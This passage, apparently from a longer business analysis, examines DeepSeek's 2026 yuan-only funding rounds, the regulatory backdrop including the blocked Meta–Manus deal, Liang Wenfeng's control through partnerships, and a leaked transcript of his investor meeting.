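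DeepSeek is not known to have received an instruction, though it may have, since Bloomberg's sources spoke of "several" companies without naming them all. But regulators had less reason to warn DeepSeek, because it had never taken outside money. StepFun, by contrast, was dismantling its overseas companies and moving their capital into China, which could take months and lead to a large tax bill.

Regulators were already giving these instructions when the fundraising formally began in April, so the timing doesn't show whether DeepSeek's yuan-only condition was Liang's idea. He may have learned what regulators wanted, guessed it, or preferred Chinese investors anyway.

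### The Manus case

The restrictions were a response to Meta's purchase of Manus, according to Bloomberg's sources. Manus, whose founders are Chinese, launched an AI agent in March 2025 that carries out office tasks such as analysing shares and drafting sales pitches. A month later the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus's parent company. The US Treasury then investigated whether that deal had broken the outbound rule.

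Manus moved its China-based staff to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for about $2 billion. Chinese critics complained that valuable technology was going to a rival country. On 27 April 2026, the NDRC prohibited the deal in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw from it (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

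Chinese regulators prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus under foreign investment and national security rules in force since 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a commentary by a Beijing lawyer, describes the decision as probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under these rules. Moving to Singapore did not help Manus, because regulators looked at where its technology, staff and data came from rather than where its parent company was registered.

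These rules would have done little to keep a small foreign shareholder out of DeepSeek. Outside the defence sector, an investor has to file for review only if it will gain control of a company in a sensitive field. A stake below 50% counts as control if it gives the investor material influence over decisions, staff, finances or technology. A holding like Tencent's, with 2.8% of the company and no votes, would hardly qualify. The instruction to Moonshot and StepFun was much broader, covering American money in any amount.

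A formal review could also have taken too long. Its three stages can last up to 15, 30 and 60 working days, about five months in all, and regulators can extend the last. DeepSeek's round took about two months from the first press report to the close.

Undoing the Manus deal took until at least August. In June, Manus's early investors, including HongShan (formerly Sequoia China) and Tencent, were planning to buy the company back from Meta for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would soon be independent again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*.

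### DeepSeek's own conditions

Most of what is known about DeepSeek's conditions comes from Liu Jing's June article for the Chinese outlet "elsewhere". Liu found most investors unwilling to discuss the deal, and presents much of the account as hearsay. The middle column below lists the conditions Liu reports.

| Subject | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of investors | A "whitelist" of funds with enough money and a good reputation | About 10 institutions invested |
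| Currency | Yuan only | No known exception |
| Smallest cheque | 5 billion yuan ($740 million), later 1.5 billion ($222 million) | The national AI fund put in 0.98 billion |
| Sharing an allocation | Not allowed at first | DeepSeek became more flexible |
| Stakes in rival labs | Preferably none | Tencent, Monolith and Zhengxin Valley had all backed Moonshot |
| DeepSeek's staff | No poaching, and no encouraging them to start companies | — |

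The original minimum would have excluded nearly every Chinese venture firm. Liu writes that very few commercial funds in the country could invest even 3 billion yuan in one deal, and several asked whether they could split an investment among their funds. Among the outside investors with known contributions, only Tencent and CATL contributed at least 5 billion yuan. The lower minimum allowed JD.com, NetEase, IDG and Monolith to invest.

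Monolith, the youngest of the venture firms, was originally set to invest 1.5 billion yuan. That amount reportedly doubled to 3 billion because Guozhi, the manager of the national AI fund, had given up part of its allocation. Monolith's investment and the other known contributions leave only about 2 billion yuan for everyone else, including Zhengxin Valley, an investment firm that was among the first to approach DeepSeek.

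DeepSeek seems to have paid attention to where the funds' own money came from, though Liu does not describe a formal check. A prominent investor that had seemed certain to take part reportedly lost its place because it had sold part of its allocation to backers in the Middle East. Neither the US rule nor Beijing's reported instruction covers Gulf money as such. If the story is true, a yuan bank account was not enough, and DeepSeek also wanted the money behind the funds to be Chinese.

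This kind of checking is difficult because a few names on a list can represent many investors. Liu traced the funds' ownership and estimated that about 100 institutions and individuals had a share in the round. Much of IDG's 3 billion yuan came from insurers. Monolith's backers included state investors from Zhejiang and Shanghai, a maker of traditional medicines and a distillery.

Besides the ban on poaching, investors could not fund competing companies set up by DeepSeek's staff, according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. This was a sacrifice for venture firms, which routinely back researchers who leave famous labs. Liang told investors that DeepSeek was otherwise willing to help other companies, even rival model developers, provided they did not poach his staff.

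The ban applied only to DeepSeek's investors. It could protect the company from Tencent, which had already hired a DeepSeek researcher, but not from ByteDance, which had hired Guo Daya and is not on the list of investors.

### The absence of HongShan and Hillhouse

Two of China's best-known investment firms, HongShan and Hillhouse, did not take part. HongShan was the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital until the two separated. Hillhouse is the investor Zhang Lei's firm. Liu said their absence had seemed almost impossible.

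The explanations are rumours. The most common one about HongShan is that it worried about its overseas backers. Many people close to the firm told Liu something similar, but they may all have been repeating the same story. In early versions of the Hillhouse rumour, the firm would invest 5 billion yuan, the original minimum. In later versions, Zhang would invest personally instead, because of Hillhouse's fundraising schedule and unspecified regulatory concerns. Neither Zhang nor Hillhouse appeared on the final list. A lawyer told Liu that investors in a yuan-only deal cannot, in theory, stay hidden.

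Overseas backers could be an obstacle. American pension funds and university endowments supplied much of the money for Chinese venture capital over the past two decades, according to Bloomberg. Such an investor could be breaking the law if it joined a HongShan dollar fund after the US rule took effect and the fund bought DeepSeek shares. The rule is less clearly a problem for older funds, because it depends on what an investor knew when it joined.

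But this does not fully explain why HongShan stayed out. DeepSeek refused dollars from everyone, so a dollar fund could not have invested regardless of its backers. HongShan and Hillhouse also manage yuan funds, and IDG, another firm with a long history of raising foreign money, invested through a yuan fund. HongShan and Hillhouse may not have had enough uncommitted yuan, or may have wanted to avoid trouble with American clients over such a prominent deal. An American partner would also have had to stay out of the decision, even if all the money was Chinese. No evidence shows which of these reasons mattered.

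HongShan's early backing of Manus, whose sale angered Beijing, is another possible reason. But Tencent had also backed Manus, and it became DeepSeek's largest outside investor. If regulators or Liang held Manus against its early backers, they did not do so in every case.

### The effect on price and size

Excluding foreign investors reduced the number of possible buyers, which would normally mean a lower price or a smaller round. The larger rounds at American companies seem to confirm this. Reuters noted that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. DeepSeek's $7.4 billion was 11% of Anthropic's round and 6% of OpenAI's.

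Most of that gap probably has other causes. DeepSeek had very little revenue, and Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that without access to the best American chips, the company had no reason to match its rivals' computing budgets.

DeepSeek had to cut its minimum cheque by 70%, and Liang supplied two-fifths of the money himself. These facts suggest that yuan were hard to raise in the spring. But the cut shows only that few individual funds could meet the original minimum, and Chinese investors as a group may still have had enough money. Liang may also have had other reasons for investing so much.

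The second round is better evidence of how much domestic money was available. Demand exceeded expectations, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* reports that the total doubled to 100 billion yuan within half a month while the pre-money valuation stayed at about 500 billion. If buyers had been scarce, DeepSeek would have had to lower its price to sell twice as many shares. DeepSeek had released a new model and increased its sales since June, so demand in the spring may have been weaker. Still, Chinese investors supplied more than 150 billion yuan ($23 billion) over the two rounds, including Liang's 20 billion.

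It is harder to say how foreign bidders would have affected the price. Moonshot is a rough comparison because it received Beijing's instruction while raising money. Its reported valuation still rose slightly by the close, so losing easy access to American investors did not visibly lower its price, though some of those investors may have obtained clearance.

Even if foreign competition would have raised DeepSeek's price, Liang gave up little by excluding it. Suppose it had added 10% to the June pre-money valuation, bringing it from 301 billion to 331 billion yuan. For their 30 billion yuan, outsiders would have received

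30 / (331 + 50) = 7.9%

of the company instead of 8.5%. For that difference of about 0.7 percentage points, Liang avoided the risk of a dispute with Chinese regulators and the work of restructuring a foreign-financed company before a Shanghai listing.

A listing could give foreigners another chance to buy shares. The US rule exempts publicly traded securities, and the October proposal would keep that exemption, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). But Beijing's security review can also cover purchases made through a stock exchange.

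## How Liang Wenfeng kept control

The Chinese investors in DeepSeek's first round got very little say in running the company. Liang increased his own stake before they joined, committed 20 billion yuan of his own money, and had most of them invest through a partnership he manages. After the round he owned about 82% of DeepSeek and controlled almost all of its votes.

### The registry change in April

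On 28 April 2026, Chinese company records showed that DeepSeek had raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Liang subscribed the whole increase. His contribution rose from 100,000 yuan to 5.1 million yuan and his direct stake rose from 1% to 34%, according to Liu Xiaojie in *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital Amid Reported Talks*. The only other shareholder, a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en, added nothing, so its stake fell from 99% to 66%.

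The 5.1 million yuan is about $746,000. Liu's article gives it as $746 million, more than twice what DeepSeek was then reported to be raising. Registered capital determines each owner's percentage, and the amount can be tiny even in a very valuable company.

DIGITIMES described Liang's 34% as a veto, because a merger, a charter change or the company's dissolution requires two-thirds of the votes and everyone else together has only 66%.

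Liang hardly needed a veto in April, because he also controlled Ningbo Cheng'en, which brought his share of the votes to 100%, according to the database figures in 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. A direct stake is safer in one respect, because it would survive a quarrel with Cheng'en's other owners. But the veto was short-lived, since the June round reduced Liang's direct stake to 31% and the second round reduced it to less than 26%. The April change had a more lasting effect on how much of DeepSeek he owned in total.

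### Two figures for Liang's total stake

Liu wrote that Liang's effective ownership was "now 84.3 percent" after the change. The Wall Street Journal report in Mint put it at nearly 90% before the round. The difference comes from how much of Ningbo Cheng'en he owns.

Exovera's profile of DeepSeek, dated 31 January 2025, traced the ownership through Chinese filings. Liang held 50.1% of Cheng'en directly. The other 49.9% belonged to two further entities, and he had an interest of about 68.2% in each. His share of Cheng'en was therefore

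50.1% + (49.9% × 68.2%) = 84.1%.

Adding his direct stake in DeepSeek gives his total before and after the April change:

- before: 1% + (99% × 84.1%) = 84.3%
- after: 34% + (66% × 84.1%) = 89.5%

This calculation assumes that nobody's share of Cheng'en had changed since January 2025, and it fits both published figures. Exovera's profile already gave Liang's stake as 84.29% fifteen months before the registry change, so Liu almost certainly used "now" for a figure that predated the change. ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* made the same mistake, putting Liang's control at roughly 84% even after the June round.

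The increase reduced the share held by Cheng'en's other owners, who include Zheng Dawei and Chen Zhe, two senior managers at High-Flyer. Their combined interest in DeepSeek fell from 15.7% to 10.5%. None of the reports covers what they received in return, if anything. High-Flyer does not appear among DeepSeek's direct shareholders, although news articles often describe the hedge fund as DeepSeek's owner.

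The next table shows the same calculation for both rounds. The registered capital for July comes from Eastmoney, and the November figures come from IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026).

| Registry change | Registered capital | Liang directly | Ningbo Cheng'en | Outside investors' partnerships | National AI fund | Liang's total interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | 10 million yuan | 1% | 99% | — | — | 84.3% |
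| April | 15 million | 34% | 66% | — | — | 89.5% |
| July, after the first round | 16.45 million | 31.0% | 60.2% | 8.5% | 0.3% | 81.7% |
| November, after the second round | 19.92 million | 25.6% | 49.7% | 24.3% | 0.4% | 67.4% |

The last column agrees with figures that others reached independently. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who owns China's leading AI companies, put Liang's stake at 81.6% in August. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* gives 81.65% and then 67.4%. Both figures could only have come from a starting stake of 89.5%.

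### Liang's 20 billion yuan

Liang's investment was roughly four times High-Flyer's estimated revenue for 2025. Jiang reported that Liang used his own money, but nobody has explained how he got so much cash. Reuters wrote that he had "committed" the money, so he may be paying it in stages.

Suppose DeepSeek was worth 300 billion yuan before the investment and raised 51 billion, of which Liang supplied 20 billion. His existing shares would shrink from 89.5% to 76.5% of the company, and his new ones would add 5.7%:

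0.895 × (300 / 351) + (20 / 351) = 82.2%.

The estimate of Liang's stake depends very little on the valuation. An article translated by Sinocism (2026), a newsletter about China, gives a pre-money valuation of 367.5 billion yuan. That figure is hard to reconcile with the prices investors disclosed, but using it would raise the estimate by only about one percentage point, to 83.4%.

Liang would have kept voting control even without leading the round, though Jiang's source thought that leading it kept him in charge. If outsiders had supplied all 51 billion yuan and received ordinary voting shares, he would still have had 76.5% of the company, well above two-thirds. His investment mattered more for limiting how much DeepSeek depended on any one outsider. An investor asked to put in 20 billion yuan could have demanded a board seat or a contractual veto, and Liang might have had to agree even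 with three-quarters of the shares.

It is unclear from the registry what Liang received for the money. At the price implied by the luggage maker's filing, a round of 51 billion yuan should have added about 2.4 million yuan to DeepSeek's registered capital, but it added only 1.45 million. The new shares made up 8.8% of the company and were worth 30.9 billion yuan, almost exactly what the outsiders paid. Liang's final stake of 81.65% is also what a stake of 89.5% would become if those shares diluted it and he bought none himself. The November filing doesn't show the missing shares either.

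He may have paid the 20 billion yuan for the shares he subscribed in April. Those shares made up a third of DeepSeek at the time, so the price would have valued the company at 60 billion yuan (about $8.9 billion) including his money, close to the $10 billion in the first press report. The timing doesn't fit well, though, because his plan to invest did not become public until 8 May, and in April DeepSeek was apparently still planning a small raise. He could also have put the money in without taking new shares, which would have been generous to Cheng'en's other owners, who had been diluted in April. The filings fit either explanation.

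### How the partnership works

In June, Tencent and most other outside investors joined a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli. The partnership owns the DeepSeek shares, and its general partner casts the votes. The investors are entitled to a proportional part of any dividends or sale proceeds.

The records for the second round show how Liang controls such a partnership. Outsiders invested through another partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, whose managing partner is the company Hangzhou Chengce. Liang owns 99% of Chengce, IT之家 reported. Owning this small company is enough for him to control the votes attached to more than 100 billion yuan of outsiders' money.

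After the June round, Liang therefore had about 82% of the economic interest in DeepSeek and 99.7% of the votes. The national AI fund, which bought its shares directly, had the rest.

The other investors in the partnership had the same terms as Tencent. The table compares those terms with an ordinary shareholder's rights, based on The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* and 聯合新聞網.

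| | Investor in the partnership | Ordinary shareholder under Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if DeepSeek gains value | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on charter changes, new shares and mergers | No | Yes |
| Financial information | Promised in the terms | Legal right |
| Priority when DeepSeek issues new shares | Promised in the terms | Normally a legal right |
| Sale of the stake | Not for five years | Allowed, but other shareholders can usually buy first |

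Some first-round investors seem to have benefited from the promise of priority. Monolith, IDG and two others received preferential allocations in the second round, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. The promise of information is harder to judge. The same article reports that second-round investors received only limited material about the company.

The partnerships give Liang their investors' votes, which leaves him room for a large listing, at least until those investors can sell. With ordinary shares, outsiders would have had 8.8% of the votes after the first round and 24.7% after the second, less than the third they would need to block a major decision. Liang and Cheng'en together held the other 75.3% in November. If DeepSeek had then issued new shares equal to 11.5% of the enlarged company, in a Shanghai listing for instance, their holding would have dropped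 to two-thirds, and any further sale would have given outsiders a veto. With the partnerships' votes as well, Liang could sell about 33% before reaching that point.

### What investors gave up

Investors normally pay less for shares that they cannot vote or sell, but those who bought such shares in DeepSeek seem to have received little or no discount. The national AI fund paid 1 billion yuan for 0.28% of the company, with votes and reportedly without the lock-up. Allowing for rounding, that values DeepSeek at between 351 billion and 364 billion yuan. The luggage maker's fund bought its interest at a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, so the state fund paid at most about 4% more for far better rights.

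ciw.news argues that Tencent, CATL, JD.com and NetEase would only have accepted such terms if they had also obtained rights to use DeepSeek's technology in their products, and acknowledges that this is an inference. It may be true of some of them. But IDG and Monolith are investment firms with no battery, game or messaging app to improve, and they accepted the partnership too. They presumably expected DeepSeek's value to rise enough to make up for the restrictions.

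An investor who wants a return of 20% a year for five years needs a share to reach 2.5 times its original price. At that price, DeepSeek as it stood in June 2026 would be worth about 870 billion yuan. By the second round, investors had a 45% gain on paper, well ahead of that pace.

世界新聞網 reports that some state investors stayed out of the second round because they refused to enter the partnership. DeepSeek still raised 105.5 billion yuan, so their refusal did Liang little harm.

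Liang also has a conflict of interest that investors could ordinarily help to police with a vote. He controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, which have shared staff and computers. If DeepSeek rents machines from High-Flyer, he is on both sides of the contract and keeps a different share of each company's profit. Nothing suggests that he has used this to take money out of DeepSeek, but his investors would have trouble finding out if he did, because private companies in China do not have to publish their accounts.

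DeepSeek also had few internal checks. Exovera's profile lists a single executive director, Pei Tian, who was also general manager. Chinese law allows small companies to have one director instead of a board. The supervisor, who oversees the director, was Wang Miaojun, the head of compliance at a High-Flyer company. If DeepSeek still had no board in June 2026, investors had no board seats to ask for.

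### Founder control at OpenAI

Outsiders don't have enough votes, even together, to dismiss Liang from DeepSeek. OpenAI's founders have never had that kind of protection. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and co-founder, and removed another co-founder, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Altman returned within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

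The Standard reported in November 2026 that Liang's fortune had reached $55 billion, more than double Brockman's $25.5 billion, although OpenAI is far more valuable than DeepSeek. The Standard attributed the gap largely to Liang's ownership of more than two-thirds of DeepSeek.

Founders who own less usually keep control by holding shares with extra votes. Yan Junjie's companies had 72.1% of the votes when MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, and after a share sale in July they owned only 22.7% of the shares, according to WireScreen. Such shares leave other investors outvoted but still able to attend meetings, vote and embarrass the management, while DeepSeek's partnership removes even those powers.

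DeepSeek's researchers are probably the strongest check on Liang, because they could threaten to leave and rivals were already making them very large offers. OpenAI's staff had no votes either, but they reversed the board's decision to fire Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to quit.

### Research and the dependence on one person

Liang's control lets DeepSeek spend money on research that may not pay for years. Venture investors often have a contractual right to demand their money back if a company does not go public by a certain date, and they can use a board seat to press for sales. Under the known terms, the backers who want DeepSeek to charge users more widely can ask for it, but they cannot stop Liang from publishing a model that earns nothing or spending a year on an idea that fails.

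The investors also can't stop Liang from changing his mind. DeepSeek's managers have told them that research comes before short-term sales, according to Fan and Li, but none of the reported terms require this or hold Liang to his promise to keep publishing models. The arrangement protects whatever Liang wants to do. In 2026 that was mainly research, but the arrangement would also protect a decision to stop publishing models or pursue revenue. DeepSeek raised its API prices sharply in August, when no outside investor had the votes to force it to.

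Liang owned about 82% of DeepSeek after the first round, so he bore most of the loss when the company wasted money. This gave him a strong reason to avoid waste, but a founder worth tens of billions of dollars can accept a poor return for the sake of a scientific goal more easily than a fund that has to repay insurers and pensioners.

The events of July show how much can depend on Liang's mood. DeepSeek had begun raising a second round when a transcript of remarks attributed to him spread online. Investors expected to sign agreements within days, but DeepSeek told some of them verbally that they would not be signing. People familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that the suspension came partly from Liang's frustration at reports of what he had said to investors during the first round. Another company's board might have questioned delaying at least 10 billion yuan of funding over a leak.

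The delay did little visible harm. In the autumn DeepSeek got a slightly higher valuation than the minimum it had sought in July and raised about ten times as much money. The sources gave only part of the reason for the delay, so there may also have been sound commercial reasons to wait.

A longer absence would be more serious. Liang controls the second-round partnership's votes through his 99% stake in Hangzhou Chengce, and most of the remaining votes through his other holdings. If he died, his heirs would normally inherit his shares under the Company Law, unless the companies' charters provide otherwise. They could then control a leading AI lab without having worked in one, while its investors would be unable to sell until the lock-up ended. None of the reports on either round mentions a succession plan.

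## What Liang told investors on 20 May

Most of the people investing in DeepSeek had never met Liang before he spoke to them online on 20 May 2026. He talked for two and a half hours and took questions for about another hour, according to 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. The host asked investors not to pass on sensitive figures, such as the number of chips DeepSeek owned.

Liu reports that DeepSeek had already settled most of the investor list and gave each institution two places at the meeting. The investors only started signing term sheets about two weeks later, so they could still have withdrawn, but Liang spoke of the financing almost as a finished deal.

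### How far to trust the transcript

On 22 May, Bloomberg gave the first account of what DeepSeek was telling investors. Its unnamed sources said the company put breakthrough research ahead of short-term sales. They said Liang had promised in at least one meeting to keep developing open-source models and to pursue AGI.

In July, a 42-page PDF presented as a transcript of the 20 May meeting spread online. According to a note in the PDF, software had transcribed a recording and AI had tidied the text, without marking the speakers. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, looked for a public copy of the recording and found none. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reported that DeepSeek did not confirm that the document was genuine, and Bloomberg had not verified it.

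The best evidence for the transcript comes from an institution that invested in DeepSeek, which told 李 and 温 that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. Liu had also described the meeting in an article on 18 June, a month before the PDF spread. Liu quoted several of Liang's remarks and described an investor whose questions were so long that Liang forgot one. The transcript contains close versions of the remarks and the anecdote. A forger could have taken them from Liu's article, but would have had to invent most of the transcript's 34,000 characters and still convince an investor.

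| Claim | Bloomberg, 22 May | Liu, 18 June | Transcript, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research comes before short-term sales | Yes | — | Yes |
| DeepSeek will keep publishing models | Yes | — | Yes |
| Companies that want less will win | — | Yes | Yes |
| Prices recover equipment costs in ten months | — | — | Yes |
| DeepSeek is up to two years behind | — | — | Yes |

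Liang's overall argument is more reliable than the exact wording. In the version that Wu translated, Liang describes "not open-sourcing" as a concession. The version on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, has "open-sourcing", which fits the rest of his remarks.

Beliūnas (2026) points out in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* that the software also garbled the names of rival models. One investor asks about catching up with "Office" and "MIS", which are probably Anthropic's Opus and Mythos. The Low Down explains "MIS" as DeepSeek's own training software, but DeepSeek would hardly need to catch up with its own software. If the names are Opus and Mythos, Liang was fairly certain of reaching Opus but called reaching Mythos only a goal.

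### The stages toward AGI

In the transcript, Liang compares the development of AI to a staircase, where each step depends on the ones below:

1. **Written reasoning.** In 2025 models improved by working through problems in writing. Liang says they overtook the best humans at competition mathematics and programming, but still could not replace an employee.
2. **Agents.** In 2026 models are learning to carry out longer tasks. Liang expects this approach to reach its limit too.
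3. **Continual learning.** A model would go on learning from its work, as a person does.
4. **Self-improvement.** Such a model could do the research needed to build its successor.
5. **Robots.** AI would help design machines that do housework and care for the elderly.

Liang illustrates the third step with a new employee, who takes about two months to get to know a company. After that, a manager can say "ask Xiao Wang to come over" and the employee knows what to do. With today's AI, someone first has to explain who Wang is, what he does and where to find him. Liang thinks models already outperform people when they have complete instructions and background, but nobody can write all of that down.

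He admits that no one has found a method of continual learning that works well. He compares the search to a lucky draw, because it takes ideas and very few chips, and anyone at DeepSeek can try. The company tries to keep assigned work below half of each employee's time, which leaves time for such attempts. Investors' money could therefore do little directly to advance continual learning, the step his plan most depends on.

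It could do more for larger models. Liang says he has seen no limit to the gains from size and hopes to train a model with about 150 billion active parameters, three times as many as V4-Pro. Training could start at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

He puts robots last because a self-improving model could do much of the design, so that order takes the least work. He also rules out video generation and 3D, which he considers good business but irrelevant to intelligence. He sees image input as a useful component and says later versions of V4 will have it.

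The connection between the third and fourth steps is the weakest. Wu objects that remembering experience is different from finding a worthwhile research question, so continual learning may be necessary but not sufficient for self-improvement. Liang expects a gradual process that speeds up as AI helps with more of the research. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the meeting.

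### Publishing the same model

Investors wanted to know whether the models DeepSeek publishes are the same as the ones it runs for customers. Liang said they are, and that DeepSeek would not release a weaker version and keep a better one for its own service. He was less definite about the future, saying only that DeepSeek's strongest model "may" also be open.

The pledge does not clearly cover a model that DeepSeek uses only for its own research. That could matter, because Liang says the first purpose of new models is to help his staff build the next one. A lab following that plan could have a strong reason to use a model internally before anyone else saw it.

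Liang sees little commercial risk in publishing. Tencent offered DeepSeek's model to its huge audience in 2025, but DeepSeek's chatbot kept its users. He has offered to help rivals even reproduce DeepSeek's models, and he worries more that they will run the models badly than that they will take business from DeepSeek.

### The ten-month rule

Liang's confidence depends on low prices. DeepSeek sets its API fees so that new equipment pays for itself in about ten months, which he considers a reasonable profit.

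Take an invented server that costs $300,000. Under the rule it has to bring in $30,000 a month. If it processes 50 billion paid tokens in that time, the price is

$30,000 / 50,000 = $0.60 per million tokens.

Liang expects Nvidia chips to last about five years. Over 60 months the server would bring in $1.8 million, or six times what it cost. This is probably what he means by "sixfold profit", though the calculation leaves out electricity and staff. He expects Huawei's chips to last at most three years, which reduces the multiple to 3.6 at most.

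He also claims that other companies cannot make money running DeepSeek's models at these prices, because their costs are several times higher. The table tests this claim with less efficient competitors that buy the same server and charge the same $0.60.

| Tokens sold per month | Monthly revenue | Time to recover $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion (DeepSeek) | $30,000 | 10 months |
| 25 billion | $15,000 | 20 months |
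| 10 billion | $6,000 | 50 months |
| 5 billion | $3,000 | 100 months |

Even a company that needed five times as many servers as DeepSeek would recover its money within five years, not counting the cost of electricity. The rule gives DeepSeek a large advantage, but it would not necessarily drive others out. A cloud company might also accept a small loss to keep its customers.

Beliūnas takes the sixfold figure as a sign that the transcript is genuine, because DeepSeek had published a similar one. In early 2025 the company calculated that its service could theoretically bring in $562,027 a day, at a profit of 545% on costs. At that rate, DeepSeek would have exceeded its actual 2025 revenue in about two weeks. The match is weak evidence for the transcript, since a forger could have looked up the published figure.

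Liang said DeepSeek could nearly double its revenue by doubling its prices, because customers would use almost as many tokens. But when the company cut the price of one model, almost certainly V4-Pro, to a quarter, staff cheered in the company chat.

Liang told investors there was still room to cut prices, but DeepSeek raised them in August. If the May price recovered costs in ten months, the August price would recover them in about six for a job like the law firm's contracts, even in quiet hours. Either DeepSeek's costs had risen or it had stopped following the rule.

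### Restraint as a strategy

Liang presents low prices and open models as a way to win. He argues that if AI comes to account for 20% of the economy, a company that wants 5% for itself will lose to one that is satisfied with 1%, which will lose to one that wants only 0.1%. A company can go no lower than the profit it needs to survive. Even a tiny share would be worth a great deal, so he would rather improve DeepSeek's chance of reaching AGI than fight over how much of the proceeds it gets.

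This familiar argument about price competition works best when products are hard to tell apart, as Liang expects AI models to become. He thinks the lasting differences between companies will be cost, then speed of development, then user experience. He also expects China to end up with only three or four developers of large general models.

The argument fits poorly with his claim that customers barely respond to price. If DeepSeek can double its prices and keep nearly all its business, so can a competitor, which could spend the extra money on chips. Liang calls computing power the biggest bottleneck, yet keeping prices low leaves DeepSeek with less money to buy it. Investors' money helped him forgo that revenue.

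Liang argues that low prices and open models keep his researchers motivated and give other companies less reason to fight DeepSeek. He also says this restraint has not cost the company anything. Wu points out that this is impossible to show, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have earned otherwise.

### How far behind DeepSeek was

Liang gives several figures for the gap with the United States in a single answer. He starts with 12 months, changes it to 12 to 18 months and then to 6 to 12, and then says "two years" with a twentieth of the computing power. In the next sentence he puts the gap at one to two years. He aims to reduce it to six or even three months.

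Two years is far longer than the published estimates of V4's lag. DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind models that customers could already use, and CAISI put it about eight months behind them.

Liang may have been thinking partly of unreleased models. He expects DeepSeek to come close to a leading competitor's current model with a model the size of V4-Pro, but sees a large gap with a bigger model that the competitor has not released, probably Mythos. A lab's best unreleased model can be many months ahead of its public ones, so the size of the gap depends on whether one counts unreleased models. Elsewhere in the meeting, Liang says Chinese companies might match foreign models on existing kinds of task in a year or two, or even in 2026.

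The claim about computing power is harder to test, because American labs do not publish comparable figures. A competitor with 20 times DeepSeek's roughly 20,000 H-series chips would have 400,000, which would provide less than 2% of the computing power Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce in 2026. A leading American lab could easily have had more. Most of DeepSeek's chips had also arrived too recently to help train V4.

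Comparing single models gives a similar ratio. Liang believes the largest American model has about 800 billion active parameters, 16 times as many as V4-Pro, so training it on the same amount of text would take about 16 times the computation. One-twentieth is therefore a plausible rough estimate, but the figure for the American model is Liang's guess.

### Revenue, agents and returns

Liang told the meeting that a full turn to commercial business was still very far off, which gave little encouragement to the investors who wanted DeepSeek to charge users more widely. He thought a plan drawn up half a year earlier would have called for advertising and shopping in the chatbot, and would already have been useless. DeepSeek ran its API with a few people and no sales staff.

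Liang wanted DeepSeek to concentrate on coding and general-purpose agents and gave specialised ones for finance or medicine a lower priority, as 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) also reports. Coding agents suit both investors and DeepSeek better because they use many tokens, which the company can charge for, and speed up its research. But investors who hoped for a range of products like Anthropic's would have to wait. Liang said about half of the core researchers were preparing training data.

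Liang thought DeepSeek could bring in several hundred million dollars of business revenue in 2026, and that $1 billion a year, the annualised rate it reached in September, might cover all its costs. But he hoped to buy $3 billion of chips in 2026, which would cost $600 million a year if spread over five years. A second year of similar purchases would raise this to $1.2 billion a year. Annual sales of $1 billion could cover the first year's chips and some other costs, but not the chips from both years.

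Liang said that selling API access could still support a listed company if AI stopped improving. That business would not justify the price investors paid, however. At Anthropic's multiple of 18 times sales, a company with $1 billion in revenue would be worth $18 billion, about a third of DeepSeek's June valuation.

Liang also expected AI to produce many companies worth a "trillion", including DeepSeek. He did not say whether he meant yuan or dollars. The table shows what 1 yuan invested in June would be worth in each case. It allows for dilution in the second round but not for any later share sales.

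| Outcome | Value of DeepSeek | Value of 1 yuan invested in June |
|---|---|---|
| API business only | $18 billion | 0.3 yuan |
| Second-round valuation | $90 billion | 1.5 yuan |
| One trillion yuan | About $146 billion | 2.4 yuan |
| One trillion dollars | $1 trillion | 16 yuan |

If DeepSeek took five years to reach a trillion yuan, investors would earn about 19% a year. That is a good return, but modest for a loss-making company whose shares they could neither vote nor freely sell. A fund that accepted those terms was probably hoping for a valuation closer to a trillion dollars, or for a listing that would let it sell sooner.

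## What Chinese state financing meant for the US–China contest

Commentators abroad saw DeepSeek's first round as part of the contest between the US and China. They argued that China had chosen DeepSeek as its national champion, that American chip controls had pushed the Chinese government into financing AI labs, that state ownership made DeepSeek's models riskier for foreigners, and that the money would help China catch up. Several of these arguments date from May, when the press expected a state fund to lead the round.

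### DeepSeek as a national champion

On 6 May The Next Web called the Big Fund's talks with DeepSeek the clearest sign yet that Beijing had chosen it as one of the main AI companies it would back. According to Reuters, DeepSeek became a "national AI champion" in early 2025, when its V3 and R1 models made it famous.

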